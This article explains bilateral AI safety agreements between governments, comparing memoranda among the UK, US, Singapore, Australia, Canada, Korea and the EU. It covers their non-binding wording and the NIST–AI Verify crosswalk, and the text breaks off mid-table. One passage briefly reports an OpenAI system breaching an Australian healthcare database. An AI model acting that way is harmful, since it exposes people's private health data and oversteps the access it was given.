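# Bilateral AI safety cooperation between governments: shared principles, joint testing and the role of technical institutes

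## What bilateral AI safety cooperation is and how it began

Bilateral AI safety cooperation is the work two governments do together to find out what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what harm they could cause and how to test for it. It usually begins when ministers or senior officials sign a short document, which is rarely legally binding. AI safety institutes then do most of the work. These are government-run or government-funded bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

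Governments began cooperating bilaterally on AI safety in late 2023. By November 2026, the UK alone had reached such agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Norway. Cooperation between the United States, a large state with many AI developers, and Singapore, a small one with many AI users, is a good test of the limits of this approach.

### Why governments cooperate

Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. The United States and China dominate the technology, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (October 2026) reports that Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population, at nearly six times what its size would predict. The figure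 comes from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude. The same article reports that an OpenAI system breached an Australian healthcare database in June 2026, which the Australian prime minister disclosed in September. Governments in this position have to protect their people from harm by models built abroad, but they have little direct control over the companies that train them.

Skill in testing is scarce as well, though the evidence is indirect and includes no count of qualified testers. In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reported that Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, then told journalists that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute. Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK a month later, while it was still setting up its own institute.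 The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) gives its reasons as drawing on foreign expertise and building technical capability at home. These events are consistent with a few institutes knowing how to do the work and others preferring to learn from them rather than start from nothing.

Testing skill is also of limited use without access to models. In June 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways to get access to frontier models for safety testing. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but noted that it sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*.

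A company that offers one AI model in several countries has to deal with several governments' ideas of how to manage its risks. At the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, delegates compared the EU's AI Act, the voluntary measures and executive order of the United States, the UK's plans and China's governance framework. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that many delegates wanted these approaches to be interoperable, meaning that work done for one can serve for another, but not identical, since national circumstances and laws differ. A small country probably has more at stake in interoperability than a large one, because a developer will run separate tests to enter the American market but may not bother for a market the size of Singapore's.

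### The basic terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines frontier systems as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, an agreement about frontier models covers different systems each year without anyone amending it. A model at the frontier in November 2023 was well behind it by late 2026.

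An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions and score its answers, rather than just asking it a few awkward questions.

A **governance framework** is a document that tells organisations how to manage AI risks. Examples are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and IMDA's AI Verify. A **technical standard** is narrower. It is a published specification of a method or requirement, adopted by a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

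A **memorandum of understanding** (MoU), which some governments call a memorandum of cooperation, is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. It normally has no legal force, and the wording usually makes this clear. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the official summary of its agreement with the United States, lists all the tasks of the two countries' institutes under the words "intend to". Some governments also say so explicitly. The UK government (2026) ended a declaration with Ukraine on an AI partnership by stating that it creates no legally binding obligations.

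Principles, frameworks, tests and standards are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Suppose two governments agree that AI should be robust, meaning that it should keep working when conditions are less than ideal. That is a principle, and hardly anyone would object to it. A framework turns the principle into something an organisation does, such as checking before release how the system copes with faulty or unusual input, and keeping a record. The organisation still has to choose a test. A bank with a customer-service chatbot might take 1,000 questions that the chatbot answers correctly, add typing errors to each one and ask again. If the chatbot now gets 940 right, it scores 94%. A standard would specify the details the bank had to make up, such as how many questions to use, how many errors to add, how to score a half-right answer, and perhaps what counts as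 a pass.

Testers in the second country might translate the 1,000 questions into Malay instead of adding typing errors, and the chatbot might get 850 right. If both countries set the pass mark at 90%, the same chatbot counts as robust in the first country but not in the second, even though the governments share the principle and perhaps the exact wording of the framework item. Malay is a plausible choice, because IMDA and Microsoft plan to test how safely models operate in different languages. Two governments can therefore agree completely on principles and still be far from accepting each other's results.

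### Two parties or many

Two governments can move quickly when they cooperate. The UK and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023 and signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024, and the partnership took effect immediately, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). Larger groups have more to settle. In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including Singapore's prime minister, issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the technical thresholds and any compulsory testing.

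The need for secrecy is also a reason to cooperate in small groups. A useful test report on a dangerous capability may also show readers how to misuse it. Testers who find that a model can break into a certain kind of software will want to tell an ally, but not thirty governments at once. The UK and Canada plan to pass sensitive reporting on AI through the channels of Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, as they announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada and France reached a more general agreement in June 2026, which will make it easier to exchange classified information, including on AI, once it is in force, according to EIN Presswire's *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026).

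In both cases the trust existed before the document, and a bilateral format does not create trust where it is missing. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was still not operational, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting.

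The obvious weakness of two-party agreements is that covering a large group of countries takes many of them. For every pair in a group of *n* governments to have an agreement, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, or 406 for the 29 participants listed in the Bletchley Declaration. These agreements might also differ, so a developer could end up with more sets of expectations than before. Countries with no institute and no AI industry would probably be the last to get agreements, because they have little to offer in exchange for a partner's time.

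This last point is partly about legitimacy. People in those countries live with the effects of frontier models, but a few pairs of rich states would decide how to test the models. Many participants at Bletchley Park argued for looking beyond traditional groupings and working with governments that hold different views. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call likewise wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation capabilities.

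Large groups can also have gaps in coverage, because the states that matter most can stay out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 signatories. That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November 2026, France led another attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Several governments joined, as did companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

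The Paris Call was also criticised for lacking enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents, but he argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that voluntary promises fail when no regulators follow them up. His argument applies just as well to a two-party memorandum, which is normally no more binding. The memorandum does have the practical advantage of assigning the work to two named institutes with staff to do it, but those institutes are not regulators. The head of Korea's institute described the institute as a sherpa when it signed with Canada's, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

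Governments have mostly pursued bilateral and multilateral cooperation together. At Bletchley Park, they resolved to support a scientific network that would include both. The UK government promised to proceed "bilaterally and multilaterally" when it reported its memorandum with the United States to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). Australia and the UK included support for a wider body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in their bilateral text.

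### From October 2023 to November 2026

In October 2023, before the summit, the United States and Singapore opened a Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue in Washington. According to the White House, they welcomed a completed mapping between NIST's framework and AI Verify and set up a working group on AI governance. AI was one of several topics, alongside biotechnology, quantum computing and defence. The US Chamber of Commerce hosted a session with industry afterwards, so companies were involved from the beginning.

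The Bletchley Park summit followed on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK government (2023) emphasised that both the United States and China had attended. The declaration covers shared concerns and a plan for research, but does not oblige anyone to carry out testing.

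On the second day, a smaller group of countries and frontier AI companies agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The countries promised to develop public evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and the companies promised to support independent testing of their next models. The companies also agreed to let the new British institute test models before release and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one. The British and American governments were therefore preparing to examine products from the same few firms, which gave them an obvious reason to compare methods.

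Participants disagreed about which risks to prioritize and whether developers should release models openly. Some wanted much more than the summit delivered, and suggested turning voluntary commitments into law, presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and letting governments test models during training. The summit left these ideas to later meetings in South Korea and France.

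On 1 April 2024 the UK and the United States signed their memorandum. They planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries. More such agreements followed during 2024. In May the UK and Canada agreed to second staff, conduct joint research and share priority access to new British computing capacity, as set out in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024).

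More agreements followed in 2026, amid growing alarm about how AI could be used in cyber-attacks. The UK and Australia signed a pact on 25 May. In the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that no country could tackle such risks alone. Canada and South Korea announced their memorandum on 8 July, and the UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October. On 12 November, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to share practice on testing as part of a wider plan that also covers defence and computing. Australia and Canada also have a memorandum, which the Australian Government announced before its institute had opened.

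Neither the United States nor Singapore is a party to any of these five agreements. Singapore instead signed agreements with American companies that year, including Microsoft in June and Anthropic in October. The two governments did sign a declaration with eight others in November 2026, but it was about protecting the supply chains behind AI.

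## What the agreements contain

The United States and Singapore set out their plans in a fact sheet on 5 June 2024, two years before Singapore signed with Microsoft and Anthropic. A fact sheet is a weaker form than the memorandum the United States had signed with the UK two months earlier.

### The US–Singapore fact sheet

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, led a roundtable with companies and officials that day. The full text of the fact sheet is in *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which had another name at the time. The fact sheet has no signatures, start date or withdrawal clause.

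Much of the cooperation between the United States and Singapore concerns business, and safety is only part of its purpose. One stated aim is to make both countries more competitive in AI. Nearly 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, and their existing and planned AI investments with local partners exceed SGD 50 billion (USD 37 billion).

The fact sheet lists thirteen principles: explainability, transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusivity, robustness, reproducibility, security, safety, data governance, human-AI configuration (roughly, how people and a system divide the work), inclusive growth, and societal and environmental well-being. The governments state only that AI governance should take "into consideration" international standards and principles, including those on these subjects, which falls short of adopting them. They define none of the thirteen, so a reader cannot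 tell from the list whether, for example, a chatbot that scores 94% with typing errors and 85% in Malay is robust.

In a more useful sentence, both governments accept that tests should take account of what makes a system trustworthy, in ways that can support the aims of governance frameworks. The frameworks are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and IMDA's AI Verify, which the two governments had already mapped to each other. A tester applying this principle would start from the items in a framework and look for a test of each one.

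The rest of the fact sheet describes plans. NIST and IMDA will continue to exchange information about governance frameworks. They also intend to map their frameworks for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to explore cooperation on testing, guidelines and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The US AI Safety Institute and its Singaporean counterpart, the Digital Trust Centre, "are planning important collaborations" on the science of AI safety, but the fact sheet does not name any.

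The two ministries will also work together on responsible AI, international standards, research, training and commercial opportunities. The US Department of Commerce and IMDA will seek to launch an AI Talent Bridge programme, with an emphasis on young people, women and future leaders in technology. The programme would provide training and networking, but would not exchange testers between the two countries.

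Both governments hope to share what they learn with the region, and mention the guide to AI governance that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed in 2024. Doing so could matter more to Singapore than to the United States, because if its neighbours adopted a framework that already corresponded to NIST's, Singapore would have helped shape the rules of a much larger market than its own.

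### The UK–US memorandum

The memorandum that Raimondo signed on 1 April 2024 with Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, is narrower and more specific. The UK government's summary covers the two institutes and their work on AI models, but not investment or competitiveness.

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methodologies, infrastructures and processes. A methodology covers which tasks a model gets and how testers score its answers. Infrastructure means the software and computers that run the test, and the process is the order of work, such as who contacts the developer and when. Without such agreement, two institutes can use identical questions and still get different scores if one gives the model ten attempts at each question and the other gives it one.

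They also intend to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The note does not explain this restriction, but an obvious practical reason is that the institutes would not have to ask a developer for early access, so the governments could carry out the test by themselves.

The institutes also plan to collaborate on technical research and to explore personnel exchanges. They intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. Contracts may be the most important limit in the document. The US institute arranged its access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI through a separate memorandum with each company, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. If a developer provided an unreleased model on condition that the test results stay within the US government,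 the US institute could not share them with the UK institute, even if both governments wanted it to.

The two governments also intend to work with others on international standards for safety testing. The two institutes are supposed to develop the shared approach to evaluations by themselves, but they cannot create an international standard without many more countries.

### The agreements that followed

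Singapore signed three agreements in under six weeks at the end of 2024. On 6 November, Teo and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of cooperation. MDDI's press release, *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), lists the memorandum's four areas as safety research, international standards and protocols, information sharing, and joint development of testing frameworks. The press release also mentions the memorandum's intellectual property arrangements but does not describe them.

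Two weeks later Singapore and the European Union concluded an "administrative arrangement", signed by Joseph Leong, MDDI's top civil servant, and Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), the work includes joint tests of general-purpose models for capabilities, limitations and risks, along with new benchmarks, research and standardisation. That description is more explicit about joint testing than the US–Singapore fact sheet. The two sides later called the arrangement an important step in MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* of their digital partnership council.

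The agreement with Australia, of 16 December 2024, is the most informative about the terms Singapore accepts, because Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade has published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. It replaced a memorandum from 2020 and covers civil uses of AI generally, including start-ups and workforce training. The two countries may take steps to "align and map" their governance frameworks and run joint projects to make their evaluation tools interoperable. They may jointly review the memorandum once it has been in effect for two years, in December 2026 at the earliest.

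Australia's memorandum with Canada is closer to a pure safety agreement. Its full text is also public, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). The two countries may exchange information and staff, coordinate work on evaluation standards, and study synthetic content such as deepfakes. They may also do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems and on measurement science, the study of how to measure what AI systems do.

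The memorandum takes effect on the date of the last signature, which is unclear from official accounts. Ayres and Charlton state in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed it at the AI summit in India. The published text instead lists two officials as signatories and gives no signing date.

GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the two countries signed their memorandum during a visit to Australia by the British minister Kanishka Narayan. The Australian Government's overview lists only three aims: to share information, do joint research and support the international network of institutes. Canada and Korea gave slightly more detail in July 2026. According to the announcement from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, their two institutes agreed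 to exchange information, support interoperable standards for evaluating frontier models, hold regular consultations and explore opportunities to develop testing tools.

The UK and Canada are the only pair covered here with two successive texts on AI safety. According to the UK government, they announced in May 2024 that they would facilitate professional exchanges and secondments, regularly share information about standards, and work towards a memorandum of understanding. They also planned research with the US institute on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society where people use AI.

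They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026 and changed its emphasis. According to the Cabinet Office, they will collaborate on interoperable standards so that organisations can recognise and adopt good security practices, and they will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. They will also hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. They are now only "exploring" staff exchanges, although they promised practical measures two years earlier. The announcement does not mention the memorandum they had planned or the shared computing.

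### The clauses side by side

The entries below give the verb in the public text. "Listed" means a summary names the subject without a verb, and a dash means the public text or summary does not mention it.

| Agreement and type of public text | Principles | Information exchange | Joint testing | Research | Staff exchange | Standards | Intellectual property | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
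| UK–US, April 2024 (summary) | – | intend to | intend to, at least once | intend to | explore | intend to | – | laws and contracts apply |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 (announcement) | – | will | – | will identify priorities | will | will exchange information | – | – |
| US–Singapore, June 2024 (full) | thirteen listed | will | explore | planning | – | will | – | – |
| Singapore–UK, November 2024 (summary) | – | listed | testing frameworks only | listed | – | listed | yes, terms unknown | – |
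| Singapore–EU, November 2024 (summary) | – | listed | listed | listed | – | listed | – | – |
| Australia–Singapore, December 2024 (full) | – | may | may share methods | may | may | may | – | confidential if marked |
| Australia–Canada, 2026 (full) | – | may | may develop tools | may | may | may | separate contracts | no classified material |
| Australia–UK, May 2026 (summary) | – | aim to | – | aim to | – | – | – | – |
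| Canada–Korea, July 2026 (summary) | – | will | explore tools | will consider safeguards | – | will | – | – |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 (announcement) | – | will | explore | – | explore | will | – | Five Eyes channels |

All ten agreements provide for exchanging information, which takes little effort and is easy to stop. Joint testing is much rarer. Only the UK–US memorandum specifies how many tests to run, and the Singapore–EU arrangement is the only other one that includes joint tests as more than a possibility. None of the ten contains mutual recognition, under which each country would accept test results or certificates issued in the other. The "recognition" in the renewed UK–Canada partnership concerns only security practices.

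The dashes need careful reading because only summaries are public for half of these agreements. When the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced Australia's memorandum with Canada, it listed three areas of collaboration. The full text includes staff exchange and clauses on intellectual property, confidentiality, costs and disputes, none of which the announcement mentioned. The Singapore–EU arrangement may well have an intellectual property clause that the press release omits. The two UK–Canada announcements are harder to classify, because they may contain everything the governments agreed or may be based on longer texts.

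The UK normally releases only short summaries of its memoranda. It sometimes publishes the text, as with the numbered clauses of the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), although Inner Temple Library's *FAQ Treaties* (2024) states that the UK does not publish memoranda or register them with the United Nations. When a member of parliament asked for a list, Malhotra (2026), in *Treaties*, answered for the Foreign Office that any department can negotiate a memorandum and that the Foreign Office keeps no central list. She added that departments may need to tell Parliament about the important ones, for example in a written statement. Donelan told Parliament about the UK–US memorandum fifteen days after signing it.

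The written rules are stricter in the United States. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send certain non-binding documents to Congress and publish them (Bradley, 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*). The requirement covers documents that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, and those that a senior member of a congressional foreign affairs committee requests in writing. It has exceptions, including one for classified information. Whether the full UK–US memorandum has to be published in the United States therefore depends partly on how important the State Department thinks it is.

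### What is usually missing

None of these documents gives an institute a budget. Australia and Canada each pay their own costs, and their memorandum creates no expectation that either will spend more. Australia and Singapore also pay for their own work, though they may co-fund research programmes. The closest thing to a transfer of resources was Britain's offer in 2024 to share computing capacity with Canada's institute. Each partner can therefore contribute only what its own government already pays for, which probably limits a small institute more than a large one.

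Deadlines are almost as rare. Australia and Canada gave themselves 30 days from the last signature to name contact points and 180 days to write a joint workplan. If that signature came before the department published the text on 5 March 2026, the workplan was due by 1 September at the latest. The deadline covers only writing the plan, not carrying it out. The institutes intend to carry out at least one test under the UK–US memorandum, but its summary gives no date.

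No published clause obliges the partners to release their results. Australia and Canada will coordinate before giving the public general information about their activities, and they are expected to treat material they receive from each other as confidential, even if it was only spoken. A partner that wants to disclose such material will seek to give reasonable notice. The arrangement between Australia and Singapore protects only information that the provider has marked confidential, but disclosing it requires the provider's written consent. These clauses are understandable, since institutes would be unlikely to share their test questions if the partner could post them online. They also make it hard for outsiders to find out whether the cooperation is working.

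Classified material needs a separate channel. The Australia–Canada memorandum does not authorise either side to share it, although both countries belong to the Five Eyes and presumably have other ways to do so. The UK and Canada intend to use Five Eyes channels. Singapore is not a member, and the public versions of its agreements contain no comparable provision. It may have other secure arrangements with the United States, but the fact sheet mentions none for AI.

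Australia agreed with both Canada and Singapore to settle disagreements by consultation, without involving courts or other third parties. If Canada's institute decided that Australia's had misused its test data, it could complain, stop sharing or give six months' notice to end the memorandum, but it could not claim damages.

The agreements also give the institutes no power over companies. A statement of intent between two governments cannot create duties for a developer, and nothing in these texts requires a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. That power would have to come from national law or the developer's consent. Without either, an institute can share methods with its partner and test public models, but it cannot insist on seeing a model before its release.

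### How strong the wording is

A memorandum of understanding makes political rather than legal commitments, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. But some states also use the title for binding agreements, as Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, points out in the presentation *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*. Whether an agreement is binding depends on the governments' intention, so drafters try to make that intention unmistakable.

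The agreements avoid creating legal obligations partly through their vocabulary. Hill lists treaty terms alongside the words that a non-binding document should use instead. "Parties" become "participants", "enter into force" becomes "come into effect", and "shall" becomes "will". The Australia–Canada memorandum follows this advice closely and also states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The Australia–Singapore text has a similar clause that extends to third parties, so a company or a citizen could not rely on the memorandum either.

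In these documents, "will" and "intend to" are both ways of avoiding an obligation, even though in ordinary English "will" sounds like a firm promise and "intend to" sounds like a hope. "NIST and IMDA will continue to cooperate" is no more enforceable than "the Institutes intend to perform at least one joint testing exercise".

The two still differ politically, because a minister who wrote "will" has more to explain if nothing happens. "Explore" is weaker than both. Two institutes could meet a commitment to explore staff exchanges by holding one meeting and deciding against them. Both full memoranda introduce the areas of cooperation with "may", which permits the institutes to do something they could probably have done anyway.

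The action an agreement promises usually matters more than the verb used to promise it. NIST and IMDA could satisfy "will continue to cooperate through the exchange of best practices" with an occasional email. "At least one joint testing exercise" is a stronger commitment despite its weaker verb, because anyone can eventually see whether two institutes have tested a model together. Judged by how easily outsiders can check compliance, the most demanding terms in any of the public texts are the 30-day and 180-day deadlines between Australia and Canada. The US–Singapore fact sheet contains nothing comparable.

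Press releases tend to use stronger language than the agreements they describe. The summary of the UK–US memorandum says the partners "intend to work with other governments" on international standards. Two weeks later, Donelan told the UK Parliament that the institutes "will work together to develop" them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said both countries would share vital information about the capabilities and risks of models, but left out the restriction about laws and contracts. When only a summary of an agreement is public, some of its firm wording may come from the press office.

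### Whether a promise without legal force is worth anything

If a government gives up nothing by signing a document, it will sign as readily whether or not it intends to share test results. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be serious about sharing them or not. If every serious government signs, and so do nine in ten of the others, a signature raises the probability that a government is serious from 50% to only about 53%. If governments had to give up enough by signing that only one in ten of the others did, a signature would raise it to about 91%.

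Guzman finds it puzzling that states often choose non-binding agreements and leave out dispute settlement or monitoring. International law already offers few ways to enforce a promise, and these choices make it even harder for states to make their promises credible. The AI safety agreements fit this pattern well.

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives the classic explanation. States choose informal agreements because they can conclude them quickly and quietly, avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and change or abandon them later. They also use them for important matters, such as ending the Cuban missile crisis.

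The argument about flexibility applies well to AI, because a treaty specifying how to test the models of April 2024 would have been outdated before most legislatures had approved it.

The need for ratification explains less of the preference for non-binding agreements, at least in the American case. Bradley reports that between 1939 and 1989 the United States concluded 702 treaties with the Senate's consent and 11,698 executive agreements without it. Executive agreements can be legally binding, so the government could often make a binding promise without going to the Senate. When it issues a fact sheet instead, it avoids a legal obligation as well as the Senate procedure.

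Informal promises can still affect what states do. One of Lipson's examples is SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union that the United States signed but never ratified. In 1981 the State Department said the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviets also refrained. President Reagan disliked SALT II, but in May 1982 he acknowledged that both sides were complying with the parts about monitoring each other's weapons. Two years later he was accusing the Soviets of violations. The informal commitment influenced both governments for a while, but it did not settle what each was obliged to do.

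Researchers who study soft law, meaning commitments that fall short of full legal force, distinguish between an agreement's obligation, its precision, and the authority it gives a third party to interpret the rules and resolve disputes. Each can be strong or weak independently of the others. The AI safety agreements impose almost no obligation and involve no third party, since the institutes belong to the governments that signed. They could still be precise, and their non-binding form doesn't justify leaving out dates and numbers.

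The strength of the objection also depends on the clause. It is weak against a shared approach to evaluations, because if two institutes both want comparable results, neither gains by secretly using a different method, and a written plan may be all they need. It is strong against broad promises to exchange information, because sharing a damaging finding about a domestic company hurts the government that shares it and mostly benefits its partner.

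Lists of principles are the most doubtful case. Lipson cites the Basic Principles Agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972, which was so vague that it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence. The thirteen principles in the US–Singapore fact sheet are much less contentious, but they carry a milder version of the same risk, because each government can keep using its own definition of fairness or robustness while believing that the other shares it.

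Informality may also suit unequal partners. Koremenos (2014) cites the legal scholar Cogan, who argues that informal agreements adjust authority to match differences in power that states cannot acknowledge formally. The fact sheet presents NIST and IMDA as equals. If IMDA does most of the adapting, the text does not record it. Both governments may be comfortable with that, but it leaves Singapore with no written claim to a say in what NIST does next. Koremenos also warns that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's insights, so the reply to the objection was a plausible theory rather than an established finding.

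The fact that governments carried out a signed plan is not enough to show that the agreement caused them to cooperate. The British and American institutes tested models together after signing their memorandum, but the leading companies had already promised at Bletchley Park to work with both, so the institutes might have cooperated without it. Governments also tend to sign with partners they already trust, so a simple comparison of pairs with and without agreements would overstate the agreements' effect.

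A better comparison would count joint tests, exchanged staff and shared methods across pairs of institutes with similar skills, access and political ties, only some of which had signed agreements. If the pairs with agreements did no more than the others, the objection would be right. It would also gain support if partners kept renewing the same plans without carrying them out, and the change from "will" to "exploring" in the British and Canadian plans for staff exchanges is a small sign of that. The best evidence for the reply would be a government keeping its word to its own disadvantage, for example by paying for a partner's work from its own budget or passing on a finding that embarrassed one of its own companies.

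## Matching two national frameworks: the United States and Singapore

On 13 October 2023, eight months before the fact sheet that listed their joint principles, the United States and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and IMDA's AI Verify. A crosswalk is a table showing which items in one framework correspond to which items in another. Ten of AI Verify's eleven principles reappear in the fact sheet in the same or similar words, so the frameworks give some idea of what the two governments mean by those principles.

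### Two frameworks with different purposes

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the bank with the customer-service chatbot, "govern" means deciding who may approve a new AI system and who is responsible when it goes wrong. "Map" means working out who will use the chatbot, for what, and what harm could follow. "Measure" means choosing and running tests, then monitoring the chatbot after launch. "Manage" means deciding which problems to fix first and when to withdraw the chatbot.

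The four functions contain nineteen categories, each describing a result the organisation should achieve, and subcategories give more detail. The bank chooses how to achieve these results. NIST also provides a playbook with questions to answer in writing, such as what testing the organisation has done to find a system's errors and limitations.

IMDA launched AI Verify in May 2022, with advice from companies including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The foundation oversees AI Verify's development. Companies use the framework to show customers, auditors and others what they have done about the risks of a particular AI system.

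AI Verify has a checklist and a set of technical tests. The checklist divides each principle into outcomes, processes that lead to them, and evidence that a company has followed those processes. Under transparency, for example, one process is to tell the relevant people that a product uses AI, and the evidence is the correspondence that told them. The company ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation, as IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out.

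The technical tests are software that the company runs on the model itself. In 2023 they covered fairness, explainability and robustness, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). They worked only for supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples to sort things into classes or predict numbers. They could test a model that approves or refuses loans, but not a chatbot.

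NIST's framework therefore mainly covers how an organisation runs itself, while AI Verify mainly covers a single system. The bank could use NIST's framework to decide that every chatbot needs a test before launch, and AI Verify to show that this chatbot had one, though neither framework sets a pass mark.

### How the 2023 crosswalk works

NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* (2023) is three pages long. The left column gives the wording of all nineteen NIST categories, and the right column gives only the numbers of the corresponding AI Verify items. "Safety 4.1.1" refers to a single process, "Security 5.5" to an outcome with all its processes, and "Safety 4.1–4.6" to six outcomes at once. The table omits NIST's subcategories and contains no reasons for the matches or ratings of how well the items fit.

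The two agencies produced the crosswalk by comparing the frameworks down to individual AI Verify items, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an American think tank. They left out the technical tests because NIST has no testing software to compare them with. FPF points out that a company can still use the tests for NIST's purposes. For example, NIST suggests measuring whether a system's performance varies between groups of people, and AI Verify's fairness test produces figures of that type.

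One AI Verify item can correspond to many NIST categories. Fairness 7.2, which covers testing for bias throughout a system's life, appears in ten of the nineteen rows, counting those that cite it as part of a range. A link to it therefore does little to narrow down the matching NIST categories.

Suppose a lender in Singapore has completed AI Verify for its loan model, and an American partner asks how it manages risk under NIST's framework. The lender finds a NIST category in the crosswalk's left column and collects the evidence it already has for the AI Verify items beside it. It then compares that evidence with the NIST category and its subcategories and writes whatever is missing. An American company entering Singapore would use the same rows to find the AI Verify checks for which it may already have documents. Either company needs to consult both frameworks, which FPF's *Crosswalk Combined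 with Description from Individual Elements* (2024) makes easier by printing the wording of the AI Verify items next to the NIST categories.

### One row in full

The first row, GOVERN 1, describes an organisation whose policies, processes, procedures and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks are in place, transparent and effective. The crosswalk lists seventeen AI Verify references beside it, under nine headings. The last column below is a judgement based on the wording that FPF printed.

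| AI Verify items | What the company does | Fit with GOVERN 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.1 | Follows Singapore's guidance on data protection law | Partial: personal data only |
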